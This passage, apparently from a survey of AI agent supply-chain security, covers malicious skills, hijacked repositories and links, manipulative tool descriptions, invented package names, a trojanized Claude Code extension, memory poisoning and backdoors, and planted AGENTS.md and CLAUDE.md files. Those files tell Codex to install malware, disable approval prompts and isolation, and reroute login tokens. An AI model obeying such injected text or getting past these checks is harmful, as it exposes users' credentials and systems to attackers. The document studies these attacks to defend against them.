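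The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security, and Zenity's article promotes a tool for testing skills. Parts of Zenity's account have outside support. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher reported the first PyPI package, and the two platforms acted on Zenity's report. The removal left installed copies in place, and users have to delete those by hand.

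### Instructions behind a link

In the Paperclip campaign, the attacker had to edit the repository. When a skill keeps some of its instructions on a web page, whoever controls the page can change them at any time without editing the repository.

AIR, another security company, demonstrated this in an experiment it published in June 2026. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. They submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and an Instagram advertisement then brought in marketers, salespeople and designers (The Hacker News, 2026).

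The skill included an instruction to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a link. The link used a domain AIR controlled but at first led to the genuine documentation. The skill passed every scanner AIR tried because the linked page was outside the package they examined. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

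Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared AIR's account with the traces left on GitHub. Three months after AIR's report, the skill file was still publicly available there. It contained instructions for the agent to treat the linked documentation as the "ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details, but no malicious code. Hoppe observes that an honest author would write much the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the address, which did not belong to Google, and few readers would know Google's real address for Stitch.

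Hoppe's reading of the file supports AIR's description of the method, but the file doesn't record how many agents followed the link. AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, and it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The Hacker News considers the method sound regardless of the true number, partly because real attackers had used the same trick for months.

In another study, AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that take instructions from outside sources it considers untrusted. Each is an opening for this attack, though most of the linked pages may never change for the worse. Anyone who approves such an add-on also approves whatever its links lead to later, which a hash or signature on the add-on does not cover.

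### New owners at old addresses

A skill's author may also lose control of an address the skill depends on. If a domain's owner stops renewing it, anyone can register it. A GitHub user who renames their account gives up the old name. GitHub redirects the old repository address to the new one, but a stranger who takes the old account name and creates a repository with the same name can replace the redirect. A catalogue that still lists the old address will then send agents to the stranger's files.

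AIR reported many such cases, which it calls SkillJacking, and its own researchers carried out the hijackings. *Plugin4Shell*, an AIR article mainly about a way around pinning (accepting only one exact version of a component), reports that 925 skills were "hijacked out from under their maintainers", affecting 134,000 agents. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* explains that the skills were drawing software and prompts from dead links, which AIR then registered. AIR's account differs slightly, describing the takeover of repositories instead. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so its account does not independently confirm the numbers.

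*Context Matters*, an academic study by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), had found the same weakness earlier on a smaller scale. The researchers examined skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Where a listed repository's owner had given up the account name, they registered it and typed in the repository's name without creating the repository. This showed whether GitHub would allow a takeover while leaving the existing redirect in place. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' names, but seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills depended on them. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could take them and informed the marketplaces.

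| | Holzbauer and colleagues | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Skills open to takeover | 121, in 7 repositories | 925 |
| Reach | Median of 25 downloads per skill in Vercel's directory, at most 2,032 | 134,000 agents in all |
| What the researchers did | Reserved the account names | Registered the dead links |
| Commercial interest | None stated | Sells protection for agent add-ons |

The counts of 121 and 925 can both be right. Holzbauer and colleagues tested only repositories with at least five stars, because they had to register each account by hand, and they did not look for lapsed domains. AIR's total averages about 145 agents per skill. Both sets of figures suggest that most of the exposed skills were little used, as one would expect of projects whose owners had moved on.

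Whether a marketplace has this weakness depends on how it delivers its skills. ClawHub stores and distributes its own copies, so a change of ownership on GitHub does not affect what its users download. Vercel's directory and a third marketplace, SkillsDirectory, used command-line tools that downloaded the files from GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that both distribute the skills directly.

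Some skills contain web addresses that their authors never owned. Documentation writers often make up a placeholder domain for readers to replace with their own. The internet's standards body reserved a few names for this purpose in 1999, but many writers invent others that anyone can register. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub containing placeholder domains that were redirecting visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors received them, and Manifold observed them on Apple's macOS. A reviewer who opened the same link on another system might have seen a harmless page.

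An agent reaches the scam only if it opens the example address instead of replacing it with a real one. The count of 349 skills therefore measures possible exposure and is probably an overestimate.

### Changes without malice

An honest update can break an agent too, as in the example of the payment service that switched from cents to euros.

The clearest case is a hosted model that changes while its name stays the same. Large providers typically also offer dated names, which refer to a fixed version until the provider retires it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so the code itself was not necessarily worse. A person would have ignored the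 marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working even though its developer had changed nothing.

A new model can also change what an old skill does. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports OpenAI's advice that instructions written for earlier models can hinder GPT-6 Astra. Many of these instructions were written to correct mistakes that older models made. Overlong or exaggerated skill descriptions can also lead the newer model to load guidance that does not help with the task. The skill file still has the hash it had at review, but the reviewer tested it with a different model. An approval is more informative if it records the model used in testing.

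A tool's output can change while its definition stays the same, because the definition need not state an output format. For example, a flight search that has always written dates with the day first might start putting the month first. An agent that still reads 04/05 as 4 May would then book a flight on 5 April by mistake, and no error message would appear.

*ProbeID* offers some evidence that this kind of drift happens in practice. It repeatedly ran the same script against a set of MCP tools over 77 days and found that seven drifted while the version pin showed no change. One measure of drift rose from 0.10 after a day to its maximum of 1.00 by day 55. On day 69, a tool that lists the folders a file server may open gave a different answer because something had changed on the researchers' own computer. A stricter check could have raised a false alarm by flagging the tool, although its supplier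 had done nothing.

Other components disappear. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills in marketplace indexes were no longer in their listed repositories. An agent that cannot find a component may stop or look for an unapproved substitute.

### How often tools change

Published measurements of change in MCP cover different things, and none of them gives the rate at which live servers alter their tool definitions.

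*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent releases of MCP servers. By the latest version, 32.5% of the tools in the initial versions had been modified and 22.1% deprecated, so an approval given at the start would cover a set of tools of which 54.6% had since been changed or deprecated. It also tested remote servers over 12 weeks and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It attributes most of this decline to incompatible updates.

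*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked server descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 3.32% changed within 30 days. If every description changed at that rate, independently of the others, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one of ten would change within a month, and about a one in three chance that any given one would change within a year. Real descriptions change less evenly, and the study measured the descriptions in the catalogue, not the definitions that the model receives from the server.

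*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* found that rechecking mainly the servers that have changed before misses too many changes, even though some servers change more than others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and also rechecking the whole catalogue periodically. It notes that the right interval for rechecking live tools has not been measured. Employers therefore don't know how often changes occur, which is one of the inputs they would need to choose T sensibly using the exposure formula given earlier.

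The official registry does not keep versions of tool definitions, so an operator can rewrite one without leaving a trace there. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers and could track changes to a server's description, software packages and remote address, but not to its tool definitions. The nearest visible sign of a rug pull is a server that keeps its name while its address moves to a different host, and an honest company that changes its hosting provider produces the same record.

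To distinguish the few malicious changes from the many ordinary ones, trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* proposes comparing changes in a tool's description with changes in the version number that the server advertises. If both have changed, the tool goes back to a reviewer for approval as a normal update. If only the description has changed, someone should investigate at once.

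This would keep routine updates from overwhelming a security team with alarms. It would also put a careful attacker's update in the slower queue, because a hostile operator can raise the version number as easily as an honest one. The postmark-mcp publisher did this with version 1.0.16. Comparing tool descriptions would not have flagged that release anyway, because the new line of code left the tool definitions unchanged.

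## How agents come to choose the wrong component

Reviewing a component protects an agent only if the agent goes on to use that component and not some other one. An agent starts with an intention in words, such as finding a hotel near the conference centre, and has to end up at one particular tool, package or other agent. Security researchers call this step discovery. Yang and colleagues write it as a function:

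```
f_resolve(Intent) → Tool_ID
```

The function takes what the agent wants to do and returns the identifier of a tool, which the agent then loads and calls. Under attack it becomes:

```
f_resolve(Intent + ε_adv) → Tool_ID_malicious
```

Here ε_adv is text that an attacker has worded to make the agent more likely to choose a tool the attacker controls. The notation is slightly misleading, because the user's request stays the same and the attacker's text is in a tool description, a catalogue entry or something else the agent retrieves.

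### Choosing by description

With a handful of tools, the model reads every definition and picks one. Catalogues are too big for that. Open collections hold more than 230,000 skills, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSeek*, so a search program usually has to produce a shortlist first. A common method turns the request and each description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then ranks the descriptions by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the request's:

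```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

Here q is the embedding of the request, d is the embedding of a tool's description, and a score near 1 means a close match. The score doesn't depend on what the tool does when it runs. Suppose the Lisbon agent searches for "a quiet hotel near the conference centre in Lisbon" and the catalogue has two hotel tools. The scores below are invented.

| Tool | Description | Score |
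|---|---|---|
| HotelFinder | Searches hotel availability by city and date. | 0.74 |
| StayLink, original wording | Connects to the StayLink accommodation service. | 0.61 |
| StayLink, new wording | Finds a quiet hotel near a conference centre in Lisbon or any other city. | 0.88 |

With the original wording, the agent picks HotelFinder, which scores 0.74 to StayLink's 0.61. After StayLink's operator rewrites one sentence, the agent picks StayLink, which now scores 0.88 to HotelFinder's 0.74, although the code behind both tools has not changed. The operator only needed to guess what business travellers tend to ask for, without seeing the request. HotelFinder's operator can respond with a new sentence of its own.

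Similarity is an imperfect guide even when nobody is manipulating it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) gave agents five marketplace skills, one at a time, for each of 23 tasks. The skills ranked most relevant did not have the highest pass rate in any of the three agent set-ups. The choice can also vary between attempts, so a reviewer who sees an agent choose well once learns little about what it will choose next time. In *Skill-Composer* (2026), an agent searched ClawHub three times for the same task and recommended 11 different skills in all, one of which explicitly excluded the kind of output the task required.

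### Names that models invent

A model that writes code also names the packages the code needs, and some of those packages do not exist. Installing a nonexistent package normally fails, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they make up and publish malware under those names. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented such invented names in 2023. The term "slopsquatting" for this attack came from a conversation in April 2025, which one participant recounts in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

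The standard measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist is by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands and by asking each model what its code required, then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

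To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs ones that models produce repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. The lists of real packages used to check the names may have included invented names that someone had already registered, and these would have been counted as real. An agent can't protect itself just by checking that a package exists, because someone may have registered the invented name.

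In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, and the open-weight DeepSeek model was no worse than the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names only from installation commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several companies. Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160.

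Few people so far seem to have registered the nonexistent package names that models suggest. Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for about six months, which made it possible to see whether people would register names from it. One of the 104 published names was registered in that time, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. The study was too small to detect a modest effect of publication. One of the 25 new packages had carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

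Smaller models, which people often run on their own computers, invent packages more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average, and 11.5% when given retrieved reference material. The rate also depends on the kind of request. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, measured rates of 0–10% for routine coding on local models but 40–73% for prompts designed to elicit invented packages.

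### Descriptions written to win

A supplier that doesn't intend to steal anything may still use tricks to get agents to choose its tool. *MCP-38* lists some of these, such as packing the tool's description with hundreds of common search terms or calling it "recommended" or "most secure".

In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such wording works on five models. For each of eight kinds of MCP server, such as weather or web search, they connected one manipulated server and five rivals with the same function, then sent ten requests. When the manipulated description began "This is the best tool in the world", the models chose it every time in almost all settings. The researchers then had GPT-4o write subtler advertising, for instance by hinting that experts favoured the tool, and revise it until it looked unsuspicious. Average success ranged from 22% with GPT-4o to 92% with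 Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI judges asked to spot suspicious descriptions flagged 37.5% of the "best tool" versions, at most 5% of the revised advertisements and 10% of the honest originals.

Wang and colleagues compare these rates with a chance level of one in six, which they assumed rather than measured. Models may not choose evenly between equivalent tools, so some of the weaker results could reflect the order in which the tools were listed. The strongest results are too high for this to matter much. In another test with eight time servers, six of them manipulated, three of the five models chose a plainly described server every time. Manipulative wording may therefore stop working once most suppliers use it, though a test with one kind of server is weak evidence.

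*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports a similar effect from combining several edits, such as adding a usage example and an instruction to call the tool whenever possible. Two models used the edited tools more than 11 times as often as the originals.

The newest experiment is the most carefully controlled, and it shows that a supplier need not boast at all. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models sets of tools that differed in a single field and rotated the order in which they appeared. They modelled the chance of choosing tool i as

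```
Pr(i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

where x_i is 1 if the tool has the edited field and 0 if not, β is the effect of the edit, and γ_i is the effect of being in position i. The input format mattered most. Among the clear effects its median β was 3.82, compared with 1.48 for the server's name. Between two tools in equivalent positions, that amounts to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4.4 to 1 (e^3.82 and e^1.48).

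Some edits that look trivial affected which tool the models chose. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was called `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the one with `recipient_id` in just 1–10% of trials. Models also tended to prefer tools whose descriptions explained the inputs, and when only the names differed, they often chose whichever tool came first. A reviewer looking for promotional language would not flag any of this. But when a request required sending a copy to a second person and only one tool's input format allowed it, all five models chose that tool.

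Attackers who use software to tune their wording usually have to test it on a substitute for the victim's model. *ToolFlood* (2026), in its review of this research, notes that the attacks can succeed less often when the two models differ.

In these experiments the rival tools did the same job, so steering an agent towards one of them did not in itself harm the user. Steering becomes harmful when the favoured tool is expensive, mishandles data or is malicious. Marketing is also hard to distinguish from an attack, because clear documentation and manipulation can both raise a tool's share of calls.

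### A fake under the real name

An impostor can use a trusted name, or one close to it, and wait for people and agents to ask for it. The malicious copies of Paperclip's skills relied on a similar account name. In October 2026 an attacker used the exact name of a well-known product.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, runs a marketplace of extensions, including Anthropic's Claude Code. For about 11 hours on 29 October, the marketplace served an altered copy of that extension as `Anthropic.claude-code`, version 2.1.313. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the copy differed from the genuine package in only one file, where 66 added lines ran before Anthropic's own code, which then worked as usual. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the added code sent details about the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set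 up remote access. The attempt usually failed because the extension lacked administrator rights and the malicious code had errors. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to Fireworks, a supplier that had exposed an access key. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, found passwords and other credentials in them, and used these to move through Cursor's systems. With one stolen credential, the attacker placed the fakes directly in the cache, which held the copies that the marketplace served as downloads. The attack also affected a second version number, 2.1.312.

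The two accounts conflict on whether Open VSX, the public catalogue behind Cursor's marketplace, ever had the malware. OpenSourceMalware said that its copy came from Open VSX and that the official extension had been compromised. Cursor says that Open VSX never had the malware. Cursor's account is later and draws on an investigation with outside experts, but Cursor is also the company that was broken into.

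A person or agent could receive the fake even after choosing the right extension and asking for it by its full name. Seeing a trustworthy publisher's name would have falsely reassured them. Only a check on the file itself, such as verifying a signature from Anthropic, could have exposed the fake.

### Packages that agents install on their own

When the Lisbon agent finds that its script needs a PDF package, it installs one without asking. Installing a package can run its code, and its dependencies' code, before the agent uses it. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that this code runs with the developer's own permissions, and that an agent may issue dozens of commands in a task without anyone reading each one.

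In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave coding agents a plain request to set up a project and install its dependencies. They tested nine combinations of model and harness (the program that runs the model's commands), with one of 12 traps placed in the project's documents. The agents nearly always corrected obvious misspellings such as "tranformers". They were less reliable at correcting "azurecore" to the genuine "azure-core", an error a person might also miss. When the documents directed the installer to an unfamiliar server, almost every combination followed the instruction.

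The harness mattered as much as the model. With the same model, one harness caught an untrusted local server in all 10 runs, while another caught it in 9 of 30. Changing the harness also raised detection of an untrusted server on the web from no runs to all 10. Testing a model by itself is therefore a poor guide to how safely a product built on it installs software. Bagmar and Saraf also found that models that had installed a bad package could often explain what was wrong with it when asked afterwards.

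Agents also make more ordinary mistakes, such as choosing vulnerable or outdated versions. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people, and found that agents picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. In *YUL* (2026), two agents declared an outdated version in 29% and 39% of runs. A program that looked up the newest release and blocked anything older corrected more than 90% of these errors. However, the same rule would have required the malicious version of postmark-mcp while it was the latest release.

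### What it costs to narrow the choice

The bluntest remedy is an approved list, which a program outside the model uses to remove every unlisted component before ranking. If only HotelFinder is approved, StayLink is removed despite its score of 0.88. Invented names are removed too, because nobody has approved them. The list works only if it gives the registry and publisher along with each name, and if the agent stops and asks when it finds no match. If several hotel tools are on the list, their operators can still compete through wording.

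The drawback is that anything unforeseen, such as the Lisbon agent's PDF package, has to wait for approval. A list also favours well-known suppliers, since reviewers will check them first.

Limiting agents to verified publishers is a looser restriction. The registry confirms that an account belongs to the company it names, and the agent may use anything from confirmed accounts. This would have stopped postmark-mcp, whose publisher had no connection with Postmark, unless its author had verified their own identity. It would not have stopped Cursor's users from getting the fake extension. The restriction also excludes hobbyists and small projects that cannot or will not prove who they are, and they wrote much of the software that agents use.

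Namespaces reserve a family of names for one owner. On npm, only the Ember project can publish a package whose name starts with `@ember/`, so attackers cannot register four of the 104 names in Churilov's list. Registries can also refuse names or treat different spellings as the same name. PyPI reported that such rules left 41 names from an earlier version of the list open to registration. Reserving names blocks few honest developers, but the registry has to decide who should get a name, and most packages on PyPI and npm have no namespace.

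Yang and colleagues go furthest, proposing to take the choice of identifier away from the model. Under their proposal, called deterministic capability binding, a verified registry would use fixed rules to translate an intention into a tool, with cryptographic proof of who provides it. They have not built or tested such a registry. Fixed rules can guarantee that a given identifier always leads to the same publisher, but somebody would still have to decide in advance which of several honest tools best serves "a quiet hotel". That would give the registry's owner the influence that suppliers now seek through wording.

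Fixed rules have worked better for the narrower job of checking an installation. Bagmar and Saraf added a program that verifies a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs, and it closed most of the gap they had found. Instructions telling the model to be careful helped only with the particular danger they mentioned. Monperrus built a simpler check that blocks commands that download and run a script in one step. It stopped all five dangerous commands in a small test, but an agent can get past it by saving the script before running it.

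## Data, memory and instruction files as suppliers

Checking what is installed covers only code, but much of what steers an agent is text that nobody installs, such as web pages, emails, saved notes and files of project rules. The model does not firmly separate this text from its instructions. Yang and colleagues call this "prompt–data isomorphism", which is why they count information as part of the supply chain. A sentence in a document can trigger a tool call much as a line of code can, though less predictably.

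### When wrong data becomes a supply problem

A source that makes an honest mistake is still a supplier, like the hotel page that gave the wrong distance to the conference centre. Most such mistakes spoil a single answer or booking. A mistake is more dangerous when it names something the agent will fetch, because a stranger may be able to supply something under that name.

Many websites now publish a file called `llms.txt`, a plain-text guide to the site for AI models. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an Israeli start-up's scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The scan found 8,265 of these files, counting a longer variant that many sites also host. On 120 sites, one of these files pointed to a code package or domain that nobody had registered. The start-up's researchers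 registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run, and the first response arrived within an hour.

The companies had only printed a wrong address, but about 1.9% of the scanned domains left this opening to strangers. The risk from a data source therefore depends on what the agent does with its statements. A person can still doubt a false statement that the agent only repeats to them. But if the agent installs what the statement names, pays the account it gives or saves it for later, the source has in effect determined a component the agent uses.

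### Effects that outlast the session

Some attacks on data work only through the model's context and expire when the session ends, although this does not reverse any payment the agent has already made. Others change material that the agent stores and consults again.

An example in Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, shows the difference. An email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the statement as a preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. The paper describes memory as two steps that repeat with each session t:

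```
c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)      before the session: retrieve
M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)      after the session: save
```

Here x_t is the user's request, M_{t−1} is the memory left by the previous session, and ρ is the search that selects the memories c_t to place in the model's context. τ_t is the full record of the session, including everything the tools returned. The memory system then updates its store using a procedure U, which may extract facts, write a summary or merge entries. If an attacker plants a malicious sentence in one tool result, it becomes part of τ_t. U may then save it, and ρ may return it in any later session without the attacker needing further access.

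### Retrieval collections

The first experiments on stored text targeted retrieval collections, which are sets of documents such as a company's manuals. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program ranks passages by their similarity to the question, much as it ranks tools, and adds the top ones to the context before the model answers. For an attack to work, a planted passage has to rank highly and then steer the answer.

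PoisonedRAG (2024) used one piece of text to match the target question and another to produce the attacker's answer. Yang and colleagues put its success at 70% on the targeted questions with 0.1% of the collection poisoned. The original paper's main figure was 90%, with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions.

AgentPoison, also from 2024, hid a backdoor in an agent's memory or document store. The planted records had no effect until a request contained a trigger phrase, which the researchers had optimized to make the search return those records. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives the attack's success rate as at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

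Both attacks assume that the attacker can write to the store. MINJA, a 2025 attack, required only that the attacker could send requests to the agent. The attacker added leading instructions to a harmless request that mentioned a chosen term, and the agent then saved a malicious record itself. Chu reports that 98.2% of the injections succeeded, and the resulting attacks had an average success rate of 76.8%.

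Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that attackers rarely have either kind of access, because anyone who can edit a personal assistant's memory or send it requests must already have got into the user's account. This is a fair criticism for personal agents, but it has less force where many customers use one agent with a shared memory, since any of them can send it a request.

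### Long-term memory in current agents

In an attack that Torres and colleagues call GhostWriter, the attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, the attacker wrote that a colleague's address had changed. The agent saved this, and when the user later asked it to write to the colleague, it sent the email to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent already had memories of a simulated working week. The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts and acted on it in about 60%.

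MemoryDojo is a harder test for the attacker because it counts every later task, not just the one the planted text targeted. It runs office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in sequence and adds a hostile text once, to a single tool result in the first session, after which the agent continues with ordinary work. The table shows results for five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, for tasks within one domain. The first three columns of figures are for a plain version of the hostile text. The last column is for a version that a second model rewrote repeatedly, using feedback from practice runs.

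| Memory system | Runs in which the text was saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Only Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, often failed to save the hostile text. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. Graphiti stored complete episodes, but its search returned short statements about how things are related, and in one banking run that the researchers inspected, these statements left out the hostile text. When operators choose a memory system for its recall, their choice therefore also affects how easily hostile text is retrieved.

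A test that ended with the first session would have missed some of the damage. With the rewritten text, Mem0 agents obeyed immediately in 10% of runs and at some later point in 40%. For Graphiti the figures were 4% and 30%. When an agent obeyed the text, the record of that session could also go into memory, creating another copy. With the rewritten text, 63% of the A-MEM retrievals that contained hostile text included at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

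All of these agents started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In a second test, the researchers first loaded about 50 innocent conversations and mixed tasks from all four domains. Agents then obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and the Letta agents never did. With Memora, 45% of runs still included at least one successful attack. An assistant that someone has used for months probably resembles the second test more than the first, so the figures in the table are best used to compare designs. A model judged which text in memory counted as hostile, which adds some uncertainty.

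Outside the laboratory, the clearest attempts to plant memories in AI assistants so far have been commercial. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, with hidden instructions in the link for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies. It is not known how many assistants changed their recommendations as a result.

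### Defending memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by when they act: before the agent saves something, when it retrieves it, or just before it uses it in a decision. The obvious first step is to screen text before the agent saves it, but ordinary prompt-injection detectors do this badly. Torres and colleagues tested a trained filter, which caught none of their injected messages. They also asked ChatGPT to look for injections, and it caught 85% of those phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. An injection phrased as a fact, such as a colleague's new address, is hard to detect because most statements like it are harmless.

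Their defence, AM-Sentry, scores each candidate memory on seven criteria before saving it, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and who sent it. The user is trusted most and unknown outsiders not at all. When the agent retrieves a memory, a model checks it again and drops it if it contains instructions from an untrusted source. With the strictest settings, the attack succeeded in under 12% of attempts on three of the models and about 20% on the small Llama 3.1 8B, and the agents' answers got only slightly worse. However, Torres and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, and an attacker who knew the seven criteria might word the attack to get past them.

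Other results are less encouraging. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content screen rejected none of 360 false memories. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when memories are saved handled directly false entries fairly well, but failed much more often when the harm came from several entries combined or from one that stayed dormant until the right context. A screen that checks one entry at a time is unlikely to detect harm that comes from a combination of entries.

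If content gives so little away, a defender can go by origin instead. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* shows why content alone is a poor basis for trust, since a confidently worded injection earns a high score. It proposes taking the lower of two scores:

```
trust = min(provenance, content)
```

A well-worded memory then cannot rise above the level its source deserves. *Utility Under Attack* tested a different rule, which added a bonus for trusted origin to each memory's similarity score, and found no usable setting. No untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one that was even moderately relevant. Such an agent would ignore a hotel's genuine notice of a changed booking as well as a forged one.

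Any rule based on where data came from also requires that the record of its origin survive. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that agents destroy this record during ordinary work. When an agent reads a web page and saves a summary, the page's claim now looks like the agent's own note. Preserving the record requires tracking untrusted data through the agent's reasoning.

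The simplest remedy for memory poisoning is to have agents remember less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving freely makes agents better at long tasks but also exposes them to poisoning. The Lisbon agent would lose little by saving the traveller's stated preferences and nothing from emails or web pages, but an assistant that follows a long email negotiation would lose most of its value under the same restriction.

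### Instruction files

Coding agents usually read a file of project rules before they start work. OpenAI's Codex looks for `AGENTS.md`, and Anthropic's Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`. The agents' makers intend the model to follow the text in these files, whereas an injection on a web page succeeds only if the model wrongly treats it as an instruction.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an `AGENTS.md` file planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the file was 13 KB long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. The length and dull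 tone mattered because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

The instructions were designed to outlast the file. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, explains that a section near the end directed Codex to add an MCP server, disguised as project tools, to its own settings. Codex starts the servers in its settings whenever it launches, and the command that started this one installed the package. Because those settings apply to the whole computer, every later session, in any folder, would have started the attacker's server even if the user had deleted `AGENTS.md`. Another instruction was to open a second Codex session with approval prompts and isolation switched off.

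Forever's researchers then reproduced the attack, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

How the file reached the customer's computer is unknown. Forever showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless `AGENTS.md`. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Someone must still start an agent in that folder, and Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever says that about half its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but elsewhere its report gives that figure for companies whose employees run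 such agents at all. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, and nobody outside the company has checked its success rates. It is also unclear what damage the package would have done, because David describes a campaign against Windows machines, but the command relied on a launcher found only on macOS.

Forever also wrote a `CLAUDE.md` to test on Claude Code. The file presented a small settings change as the company's internal gateway, but the change would have sent Claude Code's requests, with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones.

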